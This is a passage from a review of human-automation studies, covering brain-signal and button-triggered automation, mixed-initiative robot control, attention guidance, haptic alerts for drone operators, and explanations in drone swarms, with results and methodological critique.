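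In one experiment, researchers used scalp electrodes to measure the ratio of fast brain waves (beta) to slower ones (alpha and theta) as an index of engagement. Software updated the index every two seconds and switched the tracking task between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. In the other experiment, participants pressed the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. Half the participants in each experiment were controls, who each received the same schedule of switches as a partner but had no influence over it.

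| | Brain signal | Controls for brain signal | Button | Controls for button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Automation failures noticed | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Fuel error (higher is worse) | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |

People with the button reported more workload than their controls and made 43% larger fuel errors, although both groups got the same help at the same times. Bailey and colleagues explain that the button added a task, because people had to monitor their own performance and decide whether they needed help. Most participants had tracking automated for only about 7% of the time, or about six presses in a 15-minute session. So few presses are unlikely to have been tiring, so the extra workload more likely came from deciding whether to press the button.

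This reluctance also counts against the idea that busy operators readily turn on automation. But the button was not very appealing to use, because getting automatic tracking for half the session required pressing it three times a minute. People who pressed it more often tracked less accurately and reported more workload, but they may have pressed it because they were already struggling.

The brain-signal group reported 20% less workload than the button group. However, it did not differ significantly in workload, tracking, fuel management or noticing failures from its controls, who received a schedule based on somebody else's brain signals. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people benefit from not having to decide when to switch than that brain signals identify the right moment. The one exception was among people whose attitudes made them prone to complacency, who remembered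 fewer readings from the surrounding displays as controls but did about as well as everyone else when their own brain signals controlled the switching.

Neither method significantly improved monitoring of the automation. The button changed ratings and took attention away from the fuel.

### When operators set the level themselves

The Air Force team also compared its performance trigger with letting operators choose the level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants who could change the level for the image task at any time did slightly better at detecting changes in a separate task, but took slightly longer over the images. The researchers suggest that choosing the level kept participants involved in the work, and that managing it added to their workload. They inferred the extra workload from the slower image task, and their summary gives neither averages nor the number of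 participants.

This seems to conflict with the NASA-funded experiments, in which control over the automation brought no significant benefit. Both teams found a drawback, though, either larger fuel errors or slower work on images. Whether control helps may depend on how people exercise it. The button gave relief for only ten seconds, so participants had to keep deciding whether to press it, whereas people can leave a level of automation unchanged for as long as it suits them.

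The comparisons also differed. Bailey's controls had the same switches as their partners but didn't choose them, which isolates the effect of having to choose. The Air Force researchers compared choice with software that changed the level automatically, and those changes may have distracted people. Participants with Bailey's button noticed slightly more automation failures than their controls, in line with the Air Force result, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

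If this explanation is right, the police pilot would do better to choose a setting before a busy period than to keep asking for help during it. Pilots might also choose differently for reasons unrelated to workload, such as personality. In the Air Force experiment, the most extraverted participants chose management by exception, while less extraverted ones chose management by consent.

### Sharing control with the software

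Mixed-initiative control lets both the operator and the software switch the automation on or off. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested this with a robot that people could steer by hand or send to a destination. The software compared the robot's progress with what an ideal route planner would achieve. If the robot fell far behind and wasn't reversing, the software switched between manual and automatic driving.

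Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena. In one area they had to stop to compare pictures of rotated objects, and in another, noise in the robot's sensors impaired its automatic driving.

With shared control, participants finished in 374 seconds on average and rated their workload at 33, compared with 419 seconds and 44 when only they could switch. They also compared each set of pictures in about 35 seconds instead of 40, as fast as when they had no robot to drive. One participant commented that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful", which describes reliance and suggests that shared control freed attention for the pictures.

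The results without shared control came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice could explain much of the improvement. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. If it helped, it may have done so mainly by reassuring people that they had a backup.

The advantage disappeared when 12 people used a real robot to search part of a university building. They took longer with shared control than when only they could switch (350 seconds versus 328) and rated their workload higher (30 versus 26), but neither difference was statistically significant.

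Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict between the participants and the software over who was driving. For example, when some participants steered closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software treated this as a lack of progress and took over, and the participants took control back. Switches of control rose from about nine per run to 15. In such cases, the automation probably got more of the operator's attention, but only because it interfered with the work.

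### Telling operators which robot needs them

Software can recommend where operators should direct their attention, rather than take over a task for them. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) tested this with a simulation in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*. Like the simulation by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, it was based on logs of people at work.

In a preliminary study, 16 people had eight minutes to send robots into an unfamiliar building and collect objects. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Average scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Participants with eight robots could have left some outside, but only three did. Most sent in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

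The researchers used their model to work out which robots the operator should deal with first in each minute. For example, robots waiting for a destination might take priority early on, and those at risk of being trapped might take priority later. The model predicted that following these priorities would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the system. In the manual version, they chose any robot they liked. The guided version highlighted the recommended robots in orange but still let participants choose. In the automatic version, they clicked "Next" and the software chose. The chosen robot matched the recommendations about 50% of the time in the manual version, 60% in the guided one and more than 95% in the automatic one.

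Scores did not differ significantly between the versions, though the automatic version had the lowest average. Participants rated its workload as lower, but each interaction with a robot took 1.6 seconds longer than in the manual version. Crandall and colleagues attribute the delay to people having to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. Choosing a robot takes effort, but operators learn what the robots are doing in the process.

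A computer upgrade also made the model's original forecast of the score wrong, because the mouse wheel became more sensitive and the time for a visual search task fell from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers corrected for this, the forecast was still too optimistic until they included the longer interactions. They conclude that a model should be used to guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it, because small changes can make its predictions unreliable.

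That advice is sensible, but the mouse wheel supports it less than it seems to. The change made the score forecast less accurate, but the recommended priorities were still the best the model could find. The guided version didn't produce significantly higher scores than the manual one. The case for guidance is mostly that participants preferred it, with eight of the 12 liking the guided version best and eight liking the automatic version least. Several also said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they might otherwise have missed, so guidance shifted some attention between robots. Automatic selection lowered workload ratings without improving the result.

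### Alerts that operators can feel

An operator whose eyes and ears are busy might still notice a touch. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) reports a pilot study of touch-based alerts with 13 participants, 12 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants supervised four simulated drones while listening for a code word on the radio. A wristband vibrated when a drone strayed off course, and an inflatable vest pressed on the body when a drone was going to reach a target late.

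Each participant tried two kinds of alert. With continuous alerts, the wristband buzzed more often and more strongly as the drone moved farther off course, and the vest stayed inflated until the participant dealt with the delay. With threshold alerts, both devices gave a short signal once the problem was large enough.

People corrected course deviations 2.46 seconds faster with the continuous wristband and responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster with the vest's short signal, but both advantages are uncertain. The continuous wristband began to buzz at small deviations, while the other stayed still until the drone was ten degrees off course, so the continuous version alerted people earlier. For the vest, the researchers excluded five responses that took 34 to 42 seconds, four of them to the short signal. Including those five would remove most or all of the short signal's advantage. At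 least two were probably slow because the vest didn't inflate properly, but a two-second signal also gives no reminder to someone who doesn't feel it.

The kind of alert made no significant difference to workload ratings or to how many radio calls participants answered. The study had no condition without alerts, so this result doesn't rule out that touch alerts free up attention.

Some participants said they waited to feel an alert and only then looked at the screen to confirm the problem. Relying on the alerts in this way could free attention, but Donmez and colleagues warn that it could be hazardous if the system failed. Most participants also preferred the short signal on the wrist, although they responded faster to the continuous one.

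### Explaining what a swarm is doing

An alert can draw the operator's attention to a drone, but the operator still has to judge whether the drone's decision is right. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested explanations intended to help operators make that judgment. The study used five 90-second videos of a control screen for four drones. 78 online workers watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

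When a drone acted on its own, the screen showed an explanation, for example that the drone was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist. Some explanations were a few words beside the drone, while others included a box with more detail and pictures from its camera. In three of the videos, a drone's detection was wrong.

| What happened in the video | Explanation | Online workers' median workload out of 100 |
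|---|---|---|
| One drone followed an object that it had mistaken for a person | Short | 66 |
| One drone correctly detected mist | Short | 72.5 |
| Two drones acted, one of them wrongly | Short | 86 |
| Two drones acted, one of them wrongly | Detailed | 84.5 |
| Two drones acted correctly and one asked for manual control | Detailed | 74 |

Workload was generally higher when two drones acted and explained themselves at the same time. The number of explanations doesn't fully account for this, because the last video also had two explanations, and its workload rating was close to that for the single drone in mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang point out that viewers of the last video could understand what was happening without switching between the map and the camera images.

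More detailed explanations didn't help people follow two drones at once. Among online workers, 64% of those given short explanations understood both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. About 16 workers would have watched each video, so the difference is only two or three people.

The workers' reports of where they looked are more relevant to monitoring. When one drone acted, more than 80% said they had checked its video or wanted to. In the videos where two drones acted and one was wrong, most said they checked at least one drone's video, but only about 20% said they checked both. People thus left some of the automation's claims unchecked when there were more to check. These are self-reports, and a 90-second video can't show how a practiced operator would divide their attention.

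Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. Five of the seven experts accepted the false sighting of a person in the first video. But every video included some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have been more skeptical without one.

The request for manual control worked better. The screen showed a blinking controller symbol beside a drone that could not land safely. Six of the seven experts noticed the problem and said they would have taken over.
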